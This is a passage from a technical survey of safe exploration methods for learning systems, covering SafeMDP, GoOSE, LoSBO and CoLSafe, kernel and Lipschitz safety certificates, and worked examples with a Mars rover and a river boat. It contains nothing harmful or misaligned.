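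His theorem covers every stationary kernel in one dimension whose spectral density falls at least exponentially, staying below c₀ exp(−c|t|) at frequency t for some positive c₀ and c. For these kernels, exact values of q at any infinite set of distinct points in a bounded interval determine q on the whole interval, even if the points are all clustered in one small part of it, so η is zero everywhere.

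The proof starts with polynomial interpolation, which predicts the value at x using the polynomial that passes through exact values at K nearby points. For a wave of frequency t, the error is at most t^K/K! times the product of the distances from x to the K points. Yarotsky averages the squared error over all frequencies in the kernel. If every distance is below c/4, this average shrinks at least as fast as 4^{−K}, so the variance at x goes to zero as K grows. The newly known points then serve as data for the next step. The steps have a fixed length, unlike those under the Matérn-1/2 kernel, so a finite number of them covers the interval.

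Functions in the space of such a kernel are *analytic*, which means that near every point they equal their Taylor series. An analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere, so the space contains no bump like the one used in the no-empty-ball proof.

Under a squared exponential model, perfect data from the near side of a gap would reveal every safe region on the far side, however wide the gap. Noise, too few trials or a wrong model can still prevent the learner from finding these regions.

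### What noise does to analytic extrapolation

We can estimate the effect of noise by writing a draw from the squared exponential model as a series. (The bound that follows is not in the cited papers.) With distances in lengthscales and prior variance 1,

q(x) = exp(−x²/2) · Σⱼ aⱼ xʲ/√(j!),

where the coefficients a₀, a₁, a₂, … are independent standard normal variables. Knowing the first K of them is the same as knowing the value of q and its first K − 1 derivatives at x = 0. The variance that then remains at x is

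t_K(x) = exp(−x²) · Σ_{j≥K} x^{2j}/j!,

which is also the probability that a Poisson variable with mean x² is at least K.

Now let the learner run N noisy trials within a distance h of zero, and tell it the first K coefficients for free. It still has to learn the rest from the trials, but close to zero their total contribution has a variance of at most t_K(h), which is minute for large K. The argument that gave a lower limit on the variance in the local-exploration theorem also works here:

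σ²(x) ≥ t_K(x) · (1 − N · t_K(h)/σₙ²), for every K.

Suppose the safe interval extends one lengthscale on either side of zero and the noise variance is 0.01. The learner needs at least 150,000 trials to halve the prior standard deviation two lengthscales beyond the edge. At three lengthscales beyond it, roughly the width of an average gap under this model, the learner needs more than 4 × 10¹³. Reducing the noise variance by a factor of 100 would reduce these minimums by the same factor. With no noise, the function's value and first 19 derivatives at zero would be enough to halve the standard deviation at three lengthscales.

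The difficulty also appears in the constant C in the theorem of Hübotter and colleagues. Adding grid points inside the permitted region brings η towards zero, but it also makes their values nearly redundant, and C grows, so the total uncertainty after a realistic number of trials hardly falls.

Even noiseless data requires very precise arithmetic. Yarotsky ran an optimiser with a squared exponential kernel on a function from the kernel's own space. The trials crowded together so quickly that the tenth was about 10⁻⁴³ from the first. Ordinary floating-point numbers, with about 16 digits, soon ran out of precision, so he used 300.

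### When the function is not analytic

Better sensors and more trials could in principle overcome noise, but no data from the permitted region can show that q is analytic outside it. For example, suppose q(x) is exp(−x²/2) up to x = 1 and exp(−x²/2) − 3 · exp(−1/(x − 1)) beyond it. This function has derivatives of every order everywhere, and at x = 1 they all equal those of exp(−x²/2). A squared exponential model with lengthscale 1 and perfect data up to x = 1 predicts 0.14 at x = 2 with no uncertainty, so it certifies that input for any multiplier, even though the true value is −0.97.

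From the same data, a learner using a Matérn-1/2 model with the same lengthscale and a multiplier of 2 would certify only 0.04 lengthscales beyond x = 1, where q is still safe. The data up to x = 1 fit the squared exponential model perfectly, so a learner using that model could not discover from past trials that its certificate at x = 2 is false.

Yarotsky found a related failure in optimisation. He proves that for any squared exponential kernel there is an infinitely differentiable function on which the standard expected-improvement method never approaches the best value. Its trials converge on one point, and the model's uncertainty elsewhere is too low for the method to sample there. He therefore considers analytic kernels unreliable for all but very smooth functions and recommends rougher ones, such as the Matérn family.

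The case against analytic extrapolation is stronger in safe learning. A real system can change its behaviour where an actuator saturates or a part makes contact, and trials that stop short of that point may show no sign of the change. Rasmussen and Williams warn that noisy measurements can't reliably distinguish the squared exponential kernel from a smooth Matérn kernel. But given perfect data from an interval, the squared exponential model is certain about the function everywhere outside it, while the Matérn model remains uncertain. A safety certificate outside the interval that depends on the choice of kernel is not good enough evidence for running a dangerous trial.

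## When trials move a system through states

So far, the learner could choose any certified input for its next trial, however far from the last one. A Mars rover can't do this because it has to drive to a place to measure the ground there, and every place on the way must be safe too. It also needs a way out. A crater may have a safe floor and walls that the rover can descend but not climb. A rover that drives in stays undamaged, but it can never explore anything outside the crater.

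### Safe, reachable and returnable

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, work out how far such a learner can get. A finite Markov decision process is a system with a finite number of states, in which the possible next states depend only on the current state and the chosen action. In their version each action leads to one known next state, and only the safety function q is unknown. They use three operators. The first is the expansion operator for static inputs, here written R_safe. The other two are:

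R_reach(S) = S ∪ {x : some action leads from a state in S to x}

R_ret(A, S) = S ∪ {x in A : some action leads from x into S}

Repeating R_ret until nothing changes gives R̄_ret(A, S), which contains S and every state from which a path inside A leads to S. One round of expansion keeps only the states that meet all three conditions:

R_ε(S) = R_safe(S) ∩ R_reach(S) ∩ R̄_ret(R_safe(S), S).

The rover's return path may pass through states it has never visited, as long as the Lipschitz condition certifies them as safe. As before, applying the operator repeatedly, starting from the safe seed, gives the reachable set.

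### Seven places near a crater

Suppose a rover starts at its base, and these are the only possible moves:

- base to rim, and rim to base
- rim to ledge, ledge to ramp, ramp to base
- rim to crater floor, crater floor to dust field, dust field to base
- dust field to shelf, shelf to base

Only the dust field is unsafe, and the rover's measurements are good enough to certify the other six places.

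| Place | Safe | Safe way in | Safe way back | Permitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rim | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ledge | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ramp | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Crater floor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Shelf | yes | no | yes | no |
| Dust field | no | | | no |

The first round adds the rim. The second round adds the ledge, because a safe path leads from it over the ramp to the base. The rover could also move to the crater floor in that round, but the floor is left out because its only exit is the dust field. The third round adds the ramp, and then the expansion stops.

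Six places meet the safety requirement, but two of them are ruled out for other reasons. The crater floor fails the return requirement, and the shelf has no safe way in. Both would still be ruled out if q were known perfectly.

Losing access to the crater floor can also rule out other places. If only a measurement taken there could certify another place as safe, the rover can't certify that place, even if a good road leads to it and back.

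The reach and return conditions add a further limit to the one for static inputs. Each round adds only states that R_safe would also add, and R_safe never gives a smaller result when it starts from a larger set. The reachable set for a travelling learner is therefore contained in the static reachable set. The two are equal if every state has a move to every other state, because the conditions then exclude nothing.

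### SafeMDP and its guarantee

The SafeMDP algorithm keeps one set of states that it can certify as safe, and a second set of those that the system can also safely reach and return from. It picks the most uncertain state in the second set among those whose measurement could enlarge the first, and moves the system there by the shortest safe path.

The theorem assumes that L and the norm bound are valid, and that a safe path connects any two states in the seed. A single state with an action that leads back to itself is enough of a seed. Under these assumptions, two guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every state along the rover's path is safe, and after at most t* measurements the second set contains all of R̄_ε(S₀) and nothing outside R̄₀(S₀). The formula for t* is the same as SafeOpt's, but without the extra 1.

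Most of the proof also follows SafeOpt's. The new part shows that a safe path always connects any two states in the second set. This depends on the return requirement, because without it the rover could become unable to drive to its next measurement. The requirement is therefore needed for complete exploration as well as for the rover's safety.

The theorem bounds the number of measurements, not the distance travelled. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that always choosing the most uncertain state can require long drives between measurements.

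### The rover experiment

In a simulated test, a rover used SafeMDP to explore a real elevation model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. Each state was a one-metre square, and the rover could move up, down, left or right. The area included a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave.

The rover's physical limit was a slope of 30°, but the safety threshold allowed only 25°, or a climb of 0.47 metres per move. Driving downhill was always allowed, so safety depended on the direction of the move. Turchetta and colleagues therefore add an extra state for every move, so that q can still be a function of states.

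The Gaussian process modelled ground height with a Matérn-5/2 kernel, a lengthscale of 14.5 metres, a prior standard deviation of 10 metres and measurement noise of 0.075 metres. Under this prior, the height difference between neighbouring squares has a standard deviation of about 0.89 metres, so an untested move has about a 70% chance of being safe. Setting β to 2 gave a multiplier of 1.4 and a required probability of 92%. The algorithm certified moves directly from the confidence intervals instead of using L, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this run.

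In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area that it could safely reach, and it stayed out of the crater. Four other strategies did worse:

- Without the return requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a state with no safe path to its next target.
- Without the safety check, it drove across the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. The model of the moves treats Mars as flat, so every place seemed to have a way back.
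- Random exploration also ended in an unsafe move.
- A rover that always measured the most uncertain safe move, much like the active learning method of Schreiter and colleagues, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

The comparison covers only one piece of terrain, so the 80% is not a typical figure. The comparison does show that neither the safety check nor the return requirement is enough on its own.

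### Exploring towards a goal

A rover that only needs to reach one destination doesn't have to map the whole safe region. GoOSE, an algorithm from *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019), chooses measurements based on that destination. The destination can also come from an ordinary optimiser that doesn't account for safety.

GoOSE computes a pessimistic set of states certified as safe to visit and an optimistic set of states that might still be safe. If the destination is in the pessimistic set, the rover can go there. If it is only in the optimistic set, GoOSE looks for uncertified states on a promising route to it, then takes measurements at certified states that could show the uncertified ones are safe. If the destination drops out of the optimistic set, GoOSE rejects it and requests another.

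GoOSE also updates its certified set more efficiently than SafeMDP. Suppose m states form a chain and the existing measurements at each state are enough to certify the next one. GoOSE adds them all in one round, while SafeMDP needs m − 1.

The limit of the expansion is the same. Turchetta and colleagues prove that GoOSE's certified set also ends up between R̄_ε(S₀) and R̄₀(S₀), with a worst-case number of measurements of the same form. (Their formula for reachability omits the condition that the way in must be safe, but their text and illustration include it.)

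A destination on the far side of a gap stays in the optimistic set until GoOSE has ruled out every route that could still prove safe, so GoOSE may save little exploration in that case. When GoOSE gives up on a destination, it has shown only that it can't certify the destination as safe with accuracy ε. It therefore rejects safe places across a gap along with dangerous ones, although the paper describes all rejected destinations as provably unsafe.

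The savings can be large when the destination is reachable. On 800 random grid worlds, SafeMDP needed 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE to find a first safe path. In 64 scenarios from 16 places on Mars, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP, and its exploration cost was 12.7% of SafeMDP's. SEO, an earlier method, had an exploration cost of only 0.7% of SafeMDP's, but it isn't guaranteed to find a path that exists. On static problems, GoOSE combined with an optimiser converged faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt.

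### When the learner doesn't know how the system moves

SafeMDP and GoOSE assume that the learner knows where each action leads, but often it doesn't. For example, a racing car's computer may have a map of the track but no reliable model of how the car will respond to steering on a wet bend. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) study this case for a system that runs continuously and never resets.

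The *policy*, a rule that chooses an action for each state, must now be safe. The learner models the system's motion with Gaussian processes and certifies a policy if, under every motion that fits the data, the system would stay within its limits and end in a known safe set. This is again a return requirement, but the system need not return each time, because the learner can make a new plan on the way as long as that plan also ends in the safe set.

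When the motion is unknown, the learner can't steer exactly to the state it wants to measure, a difficulty SafeMDP doesn't have. Prajapat and colleagues solve this by choosing a certified policy that would pass through a highly uncertain state under at least one of the possible motions. If the real path stays close to the planned one, the learner gets data near that state. Otherwise, the model was inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the learner has collected data there.

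The proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system always stays within its limits and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. By then the learner can certify every policy that is safe by a margin of ε and connected to the policies it already trusts, apart from a short extra manoeuvre to get into the starting position. The proof assumes that the system can stay in the known safe set indefinitely and can move between any two states in it within a fixed time.

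For static inputs, more trials can make ε as small as we like. Here the disturbances limit it. Exploration ends when the uncertainty about the next state is below

ε_d = ε_c + L_w · (ε_c + η) · Σ (L + L_w)^i, with i from 0 to H − 1.

In this formula, η is the largest disturbance per step, H is the number of steps in a plan, and L and L_w are the Lipschitz constants of the motion and of the model's uncertainty. The user can make ε_c as small as desired. With L = 1, L_w = 0.1 and H = 50, the sum is about 1,164. A disturbance of one centimetre then makes ε_d at least 1.16 metres, so the theorem would not guarantee a way through a narrow passage. Part of this limit is real, because disturbances push the system off course and more data can't remove them. But the factor of 1,164 comes from a worst case in which errors grow at every step.

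Prajapat and colleagues tested their reward-seeking version, SageDynX, on simulated models of a drone with six state dimensions and a car with four. Over ten random seeds, its total regret (the accumulated shortfall compared with a controller that knows the dynamics) was about a tenth that of two baselines. One baseline did no learning, and the other explored first and optimised later. Both tasks were to follow a reference path, so they tested how efficiently the method learns, not how far the safe region can expand.

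### Disconnected policies

The guarantee covers only connected policies because, according to Prajapat and colleagues, finding a disconnected safe policy would require trying policies that might be unsafe. Two policies are connected if one can be changed gradually into the other with every policy in between also safe. This is different from a connection between states.

For example, suppose the rover drives all the way around a large boulder and returns to base. This trip can't be gradually changed into staying at base without some intermediate trip passing through the boulder, so the two policies are disconnected. But the rover can drive halfway round on one side and back, then do the same on the other side, and both of these trips are connected to staying at base. From them, the rover learns how it moves everywhere on the circuit, so it may then be able to certify the full trip.

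The theorem doesn't cover the circuit, but the algorithm accepts any policy that passes its safety check, connected or not. Prajapat and colleagues are right to be pessimistic about policies that pass through states the learner can't safely visit. But a disconnected policy that uses only familiar states is much easier to discover than a static input on the far side of a gap.

The same applies to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), where the system resets after every episode. The learner can choose any certified policy for the next episode, so this is the static problem with a whole policy as the input x. A policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode is at most d, so q is minus the expected cost and T = −d. A single episode can cost more than d without violating the constraint.

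To certify a policy, Vignola and colleagues draw M possible motions from the Gaussian process prior, adjust them to fit the data, and require the policy to satisfy a slightly stricter cost limit under all of them. If one of the samples is close enough to the true motion, the policy is safe. The theory can require a very large M. For a four-dimensional state, B = 2 and δ = 5%, one part of the formula alone requires about 8,900 samples, and the rest increases the number. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice.

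The paper proves that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy among those that are safe by a margin ξ and connected to the policies it trusted at the start. A smaller ξ can join regions that were separate, just as a smaller ε opens a corridor close to the threshold. The algorithm also searches all policies that pass the safety check, so it can select one from a region not connected to the initial policies if the data happen to certify it, although the paper says that safe updates can't reach such regions.

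In simulations of a pendulum and a cart with a pole, over five seeds, the method met the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible performance. A version that checked only the average predicted motion violated the limit in both tasks. On a real remote-controlled race car, the method improved on the initial policy and stayed safe in three runs. For the car, the method used an ensemble of neural networks trained beforehand on real drives, and the theorem doesn't cover such models.

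### An equilibrium between zone and model

A learner can collect data only where it knows how to stay safe, and it needs data to know where that is. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) ask where this mutual dependence reaches equilibrium.

Yang and colleagues use an *uncertain model*, which gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the known safety constraint and every possible next state again has an action in the zone, so the system can continue safely forever. Their method alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and using data from that zone, together with a Lipschitz condition, to rule out as many possible transitions as it can. They prove that the zone never shrinks, the model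 never becomes less certain, and both converge to an equilibrium at which neither can improve. Finding the best model exactly is NP-hard, so their practical algorithm approximates it. On classic control tasks, it converged within a few iterations without violating a constraint.

A state can belong to a feasible zone even if the system cannot return from it. If the rover can park safely on the crater floor, the floor can belong to a feasible zone, although SafeMDP would exclude it. Yang and colleagues can omit the return requirement because they assume that the learner can start each run in any state, so a rover that gets stuck in one run can explore the rest of the area in another.

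A boat on a river, an example that is not in the paper, shows how the two limits differ. The boat can drive at up to 1 metre per second against the current, and a waterfall lies 20 metres downstream. The current is 0.5 metres per second at the start and increases by 0.1 per metre until it reaches 1.2 at 7 metres. It then decreases at the same rate to zero at 19 metres and stays at zero. The learner knows where the waterfall is and that the current changes by at most 0.1 per metre.

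The boat can hold its position up to 5 metres. Between 5 and 9 metres the current is too strong and carries it slowly downstream, but from 9 metres on it can hold its position again. So the boat is never in danger if steered correctly. A learner that starts upstream can't know this, because its data up to 5 metres are consistent with a current that keeps increasing all the way to the waterfall. Its zone therefore ends at 5 metres.

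This is the static limit in another form. The spare power, 1 minus the current, acts as the safety function q, with T = 0 and an apparent gap from 5 to 9 metres. Yet the boat would not come to harm anywhere in the gap. If the learner knew the whole current, or had a backup policy it could trust beyond 5 metres, it could enter the fast stretch safely. It still could not return from the calm water, so requiring it to be able to return would keep it upstream even with perfect knowledge.

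The equilibrium also depends on the starting point. Suppose instead that the learner first explores the river from 9 metres to the waterfall. It then knows that the boat can stop at 9 metres. Even in the strongest current consistent with its data, a boat anywhere upstream would drift towards 9 metres but not past it. The learner can therefore certify the whole river as safe, including the fast stretch that a learner starting upstream could never enter.

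## When the smoothness constants are unknown or wrong

The learner on the river relied on being told that the current changes by at most 0.1 per metre. It could not have checked that figure from the stretch it could safely visit. Every bound on reach depends on a number of this kind. A Lipschitz certificate needs L, a kernel certificate needs B and a lengthscale, and a Gaussian process certificate needs a lengthscale and a multiplier.

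The table shows how far one noiseless trial reaches if the user halves or doubles a constant. As in the running example, the trial returns v = 0.5, and T = 0. The kernel rows use the textbook bound, in which B is also the multiplier.

| Constant | Radius if halved | Radius as given | Radius if doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L = 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| B = 1 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| ℓ = 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

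Choosing a lower L, a lower B or a longer lengthscale is less cautious. The tightest kernel bound is even more sensitive to B. Halving B from 1 to 0.5 makes it equal to the observed value, and the bound then certifies every input as safe, however far it is from the observation.

### A Lipschitz constant doubled and halved

The function from the earlier example rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, then falls, reaching the threshold T = 0 at x = 4 and −0.5 at x = 5. Its slope is never steeper than 0.5, so the smallest valid constant is L = 0.5. The earlier table used twice that, L = 1, which is also valid. Suppose the learner starts at x = 3, where it measures q = 0.5 exactly.

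With the correct constant, that trial certifies everything from 2 to 4, the edge of the safe region. With L = 1, it certifies only 2.5 to 3.5. More steps can make up for this on a continuous domain, but on a grid the learner may be unable to take any. Suppose grid points are 0.5 apart and the seed is x = 3.5, where q = 0.25. With L = 1, the certified radius is 0.25, so the learner cannot reach another grid point. With L = 0.5, it could have covered the whole region from 0 to 4 from the same seed.

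With L = 0.25, the trial at x = 3 certifies everything from 1 to 5, including the unsafe stretch beyond 4. If the learner next measures q = 1 at x = 2, it certifies inputs up to x = 6, including the whole gap. These two measurements prove that the constant is wrong, because q changed by 0.5 over a distance of 1, and a program could check for that. But the learner could just as easily have chosen x = 5, which is unsafe, for its second trial. And if the function is gentle in the interior and steep at the edge, measurements in the interior won't reveal that the constant is wrong.

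Measurements can therefore show that L is too low, but not that it is high enough. When no failure is acceptable, Fiedler and colleagues reject methods that estimate L from data, because the trials needed for the estimate must themselves be safe.

### Heuristic multipliers

Fiedler and colleagues (2024) say that every SafeOpt implementation they know of replaces the valid multiplier with a heuristic, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4. The valid multiplier depends on B, which is unknown in practice, and the early formulas for the multiplier are so conservative that they can stop exploration. A constant works well in many applications, but SafeOpt's safety theorem no longer applies.

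To see how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and simulated 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With a multiplier of 2, the confidence intervals failed to contain the entire true function in 27% of the data sets on average. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so the intervals were far less reliable for some functions than for others. All the readings came from a quarter of the range on which the intervals were checked, so the test includes extrapolation, which safe exploration requires.

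They then ran 10,000 complete searches, of 20 trials each, for each of 100 functions. For the runs with a specified B, they used a newer formula for the multiplier, which replaces the largest possible information gain with the information in the trials actually run. "Final performance" is how far the recommended input's value lies above the threshold, as a share of the best possible. The last column shows the results for their own method, LoSBO.

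| | Multiplier 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (true) | B = 20 | LoSBO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that never started | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% | 0.02% |
| Runs with an unsafe trial | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, for the worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 90.9% |

Setting the smoothness constant B to twice its true value more than doubled the share of runs that never started. Setting it to a quarter of its true value caused unsafe trials in under 1% of runs overall, but in 13% of runs on the worst function. The worst function matters because someone tuning a machine has only one function and can't tell beforehand whether it is an easy one.

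Even with a correct B, SafeOpt can run unsafe trials if the lengthscale is wrong. It did so when given the true norm and a lengthscale four times too long. Fiedler and colleagues report that 12.57% of all runs were unsafe, but they also report 943 unsafe runs in 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. One of these figures must be wrong, since the worst function's rate can't be lower than the average. A lengthscale five times too short reduced performance more than one that was too long. Using a squared exponential kernel for rougher Matérn-3/2 functions made little difference as long as the lengthscale was right.

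In these experiments, Fiedler and colleagues always drew the seed from the same safe stretch as the best input. A learner could succeed without leaving that stretch, so the experiments don't test how it handles gaps between safe stretches.

### Why B is hard to justify

Fiedler and colleagues explain that the known formulas for the RKHS norm don't give engineers a usable upper bound. Some formulas use the function's values at finitely many inputs, but they need exact values and in practice give only lower bounds. In the earlier example, values of 1 and −1 at inputs less than half a lengthscale apart prove that the norm is at least 4.5, but no measurement at those two inputs can show that the norm is at most 10.

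Another formula, which expresses the norm in terms of the function's frequencies, shows why intuition about B fails. (The following figures are not in their paper.) Under the squared exponential kernel, a ripple with a wavelength of 1.26 lengthscales has the same norm as a slow wave of the same extent and about 500 times the height. If the slow part of q has height 1, adding a ripple of height 0.002 raises the norm by about 40%. A sensor with the noise levels used in these examples would barely detect the ripple. It changes the slope by at most 0.01 per lengthscale, so it hardly affects L.

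Choosing a very large B as a precaution stops exploration and still requires some idea of how large B must be for the function at hand. If the lengthscale is wrong, q may not belong to the kernel's function space, and then no finite B is valid.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate B during the run instead. They draw random functions that fit the readings so far and use one of the largest norms among them. To be 99.9% confident that the estimate has a 90% chance of being high enough, they need at least 89 functions. They report that their method performed better and was safer than SafeOpt with a guessed norm, both in simulations and on a real pendulum. But the guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Those norms, and therefore the estimate of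 B, depend on how large the random coefficients can be, which the user still has to choose.

### LoSBO

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on B. They propose Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), which instead relies on L and on a limit E on the size of any measurement error.

1. Run a trial at a certified input x′ and record the reading z.
2. Subtract E. The true value q(x′) is at least z − E.
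3. Certify every x for which z − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ T, and keep all earlier certifications.
4. Update a Gaussian process with the reading. Use its confidence intervals to find the certified inputs that might enlarge the set or turn out to be the best, and try the most uncertain of them next.

With a reading of 0.5, E = 0.1, L = 2 and T = 0, the certified radius is 0.2. If L and E are valid, every trial x within the certified radius of x′ is safe with certainty, not just with high probability, because q(x) ≥ q(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ z − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ T. The Gaussian process affects only step 4, so the user can change its lengthscale or multiplier during a run without risking an unsafe trial.

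That freedom explains why LoSBO did better in the table than SafeOpt with the true norm. LoSBO chose its trials using a multiplier of 2, which is too small for functions of norm 10, but this could not affect safety. The comparison favoured both methods because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%. The results therefore don't show how LoSBO performs when an engineer has to estimate L.

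LoSBO gives up several things in return. It can't guarantee safety under normally distributed noise, which has no upper limit, so no E is valid for it. It can't average repeated readings, because each certificate uses only the highest reading at an input. It also can't cross a gap, because it certifies only Lipschitz balls. Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the true error limit, so that a safe trial never returns a reading below T and triggers a false alarm. In their experiments the errors were at most 0.01 and E was 0.02. Even the highest possible reading then puts the lower limit 0.01 below the true value, so LoSBO can never expand from an input whose true value is less than 0.01 above T.

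LoSBO also loses SafeOpt's guarantee of full expansion. The proof of that guarantee depends on SafeOpt using the same confidence intervals to certify inputs and to decide where to look next. LoSBO may skip an input that would have enlarged the safe set because its Gaussian process is overconfident. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that such failures exist but did not see one, and they note that the user can raise the multiplier if exploration is poor. But the user may not notice, because a run that has missed part of the safe region can look like one that has finished. The certificates themselves would still allow full expansion on a finite grid if errors sometimes came close to +E. A learner that kept returning to every certified input would then eventually cover the reachable set, though it would waste many trials.

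A variant called LoS-GP-UCB searches inside each certified ball without a grid, so grid spacing can't stop it from getting through a narrow corridor. Fiedler and colleagues ran it on problems with up to ten dimensions. According to *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025), tuning a vehicle controller with LoS-GP-UCB was the first use of Lipschitz-only certification on a real-world safety-critical problem.

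### Certifying without L

By contrast, the version of SafeOpt used on the drone certifies inputs without L. Its trials are still safe if the multiplier is valid, but it loses the guarantee of exploration. SafeOpt's proof uses L to show that once the learner knows q(x′) accurately enough, the inputs around x′ join the safe set. Without L, even knowing q(x′) exactly may not be enough to certify any of them.

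Suppose the kernel is squared exponential, T = 0 and the user picks B = 5 to be cautious. An exact reading of 0.5 at the seed then certifies only inputs within 0.10 lengthscales of it. If grid points are 0.2 lengthscales apart, the safe set contains only the seed, and repeating the trial does not expand it. A learner that also knew q changes by at most 0.5 per lengthscale could certify five grid points on either side.

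The kernel-distance rule in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* restores the guarantee of full expansion, but in this example its radius is also 0.10 lengthscales. The reachable set is then just the seed, so the guarantee does not ensure any expansion beyond it.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) keeps L but replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average. Its algorithm, CoLSafe, estimates q at an input by averaging the readings within a distance λ. The value of q can change by up to Lλ over that distance, so the error bound is Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks as readings accumulate. CoLSafe then uses L to certify neighbouring inputs as safe, as SafeOpt does. If L is too low, the error bound is too small and the certified radius is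 too large.

CoLSafe guarantees expansion when the set of inputs is finite and L is known. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and the run ends after finitely many trials with a nearly optimal input from the reachable set. But the ε that defines this set must be greater than 2Lλ. In the robot tests, L was 1.75 and λ was 0.5, so the theorem covers expansion only from inputs whose margin exceeds 1.75. A smaller λ lowers this limit, but fewer readings count towards each estimate.

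In simulations of a robot arm with seven joints, CoLSafe's certified set stopped growing within 60 trials. SafeOpt's set grew more slowly but was larger after 400 trials. By the last of 410 trials, SafeOpt took about an hour to choose the next input, while CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds. On a real arm, CoLSafe improved three controller gains faster than SafeOpt and caused no failures. Baumann and colleagues recommend SafeOpt when computing time is plentiful and the aim is to explore as much of the safe region as possible.

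The scenario programming method, from December 2025, deals with a different unknown, the noise. It requires a known B and a noise distribution that the user can sample. In each round it draws simulated noise values and uses the largest as its noise limit. With one function and the paper's settings, this takes 71 draws in the first round and 171 in the 200th. Each reading has up to a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. The safety proof treats this 10% as if it covered all readings together, which doesn't follow, although the slack in the method probably makes the mistake harmless. The method still guarantees expansion but, as noted earlier, may not have a finite stopping time.

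In a test with heavy-tailed noise, ordinary confidence intervals led to unsafe trials, and the new method's intervals did not. But the comparison was uneven, because the ordinary method assumed a noise level of 0.00001, while the scale of the real noise at x = 0.5 was 0.1, or 10,000 times as large. So the result is mainly another example of an overly optimistic constant.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, from April 2026, uses neither L nor B. The user describes how to generate random functions, for example as sums of kernel bumps with random heights. The algorithm generates many such functions that fit the data and takes their lowest and highest values at each input as its bounds. This also works for functions with jumps. In one example with 1,000 grid points, the standard theory required 21,338 functions, while a refined version needed 1,877 in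 total.

The method assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the generated ones, so the user's model replaces L and B. In a test on a real pendulum, that model included a lengthscale of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for the bump heights. All 20 trials were safe. The guarantee allows each trial a 10% risk of being unsafe, so even if every trial had independently carried that full risk, all 20 would have been safe about 12% of the time. The method does not guarantee that the safe region will expand.

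### What a bound is worth if nobody can check the constant

Fiedler and colleagues think a guarantee based on B is of little use where a single failure is unacceptable, because there is no tuning phase in which to find out that B is wrong. They describe SafeOpt in practice as cautious rather than safe. That is enough for many users, and they say that if a robot can survive a crash, a few failures may be acceptable in exchange for bolder exploration.

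The function-based paper objects to replacing B with L because L is usually unknown too. It says existing ways of estimating either constant are heuristic or give guarantees over random functions, not for the one function at hand. Its own guarantee also holds only over random functions. Physics or a simulator can at least help engineers choose L, though Fiedler and colleagues accept that engineers must judge it case by case.

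L is easier to set conservatively than B. An engineer who is unsure of L can triple the estimate, knowing that steps will be a third as long and the grid may need to be finer. The engineer can't choose a generous B in the same way without knowing whether its true value is nearer 2 or 200. The engineer can also compute the certified set for several values of L before running a trial. If the next input is certified even with twice the best estimate, an error in L is less likely to matter. If it is certified only with the lowest plausible value, its safety depends on a guess about L.

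Some conclusions don't depend on the value of the Lipschitz constant L. If a practitioner knows only that q has some finite Lipschitz constant, they can't tell whether the next trial is safe, but they know that a learner relying only on a valid L will not cross a gap.

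## Knowledge that carries safety across a gap

A learner can rarely explore much farther with a typical kernel than with a Lipschitz constant. Both limits on its reach depend on assumptions about where the data come from, whether anyone can stop a trial, how q behaves, where the seeds are, and how much risk is acceptable. Replacing any of these assumptions can extend the learner's reach, but each replacement can fail in its own way.

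| Premise dropped | What replaces it | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All data come from the system under test | Data from a similar system | The two systems differ beyond the gap |
| Nobody can stop a trial once it starts | A backup controller that takes over | The backup starts too late or doesn't work |
| Distant values of q are nearly unrelated | A known overall shape, such as a line | q departs from that shape outside the data |
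| All seeds are in one safe region | Expert-supplied seeds in several regions | A seed is unsafe |
| Every trial must be very likely safe | A tolerance for some unsafe trials | Some trials are unsafe, as expected |

### Data from a similar system

Engineers often test a new machine after testing a similar one or running a simulation. Li and colleagues call the earlier system the *source* and the new one the *target*, and model their safety functions together. Their main model writes the target's safety function as the source's plus a difference:

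q(x) = q_s(x) + r(x).

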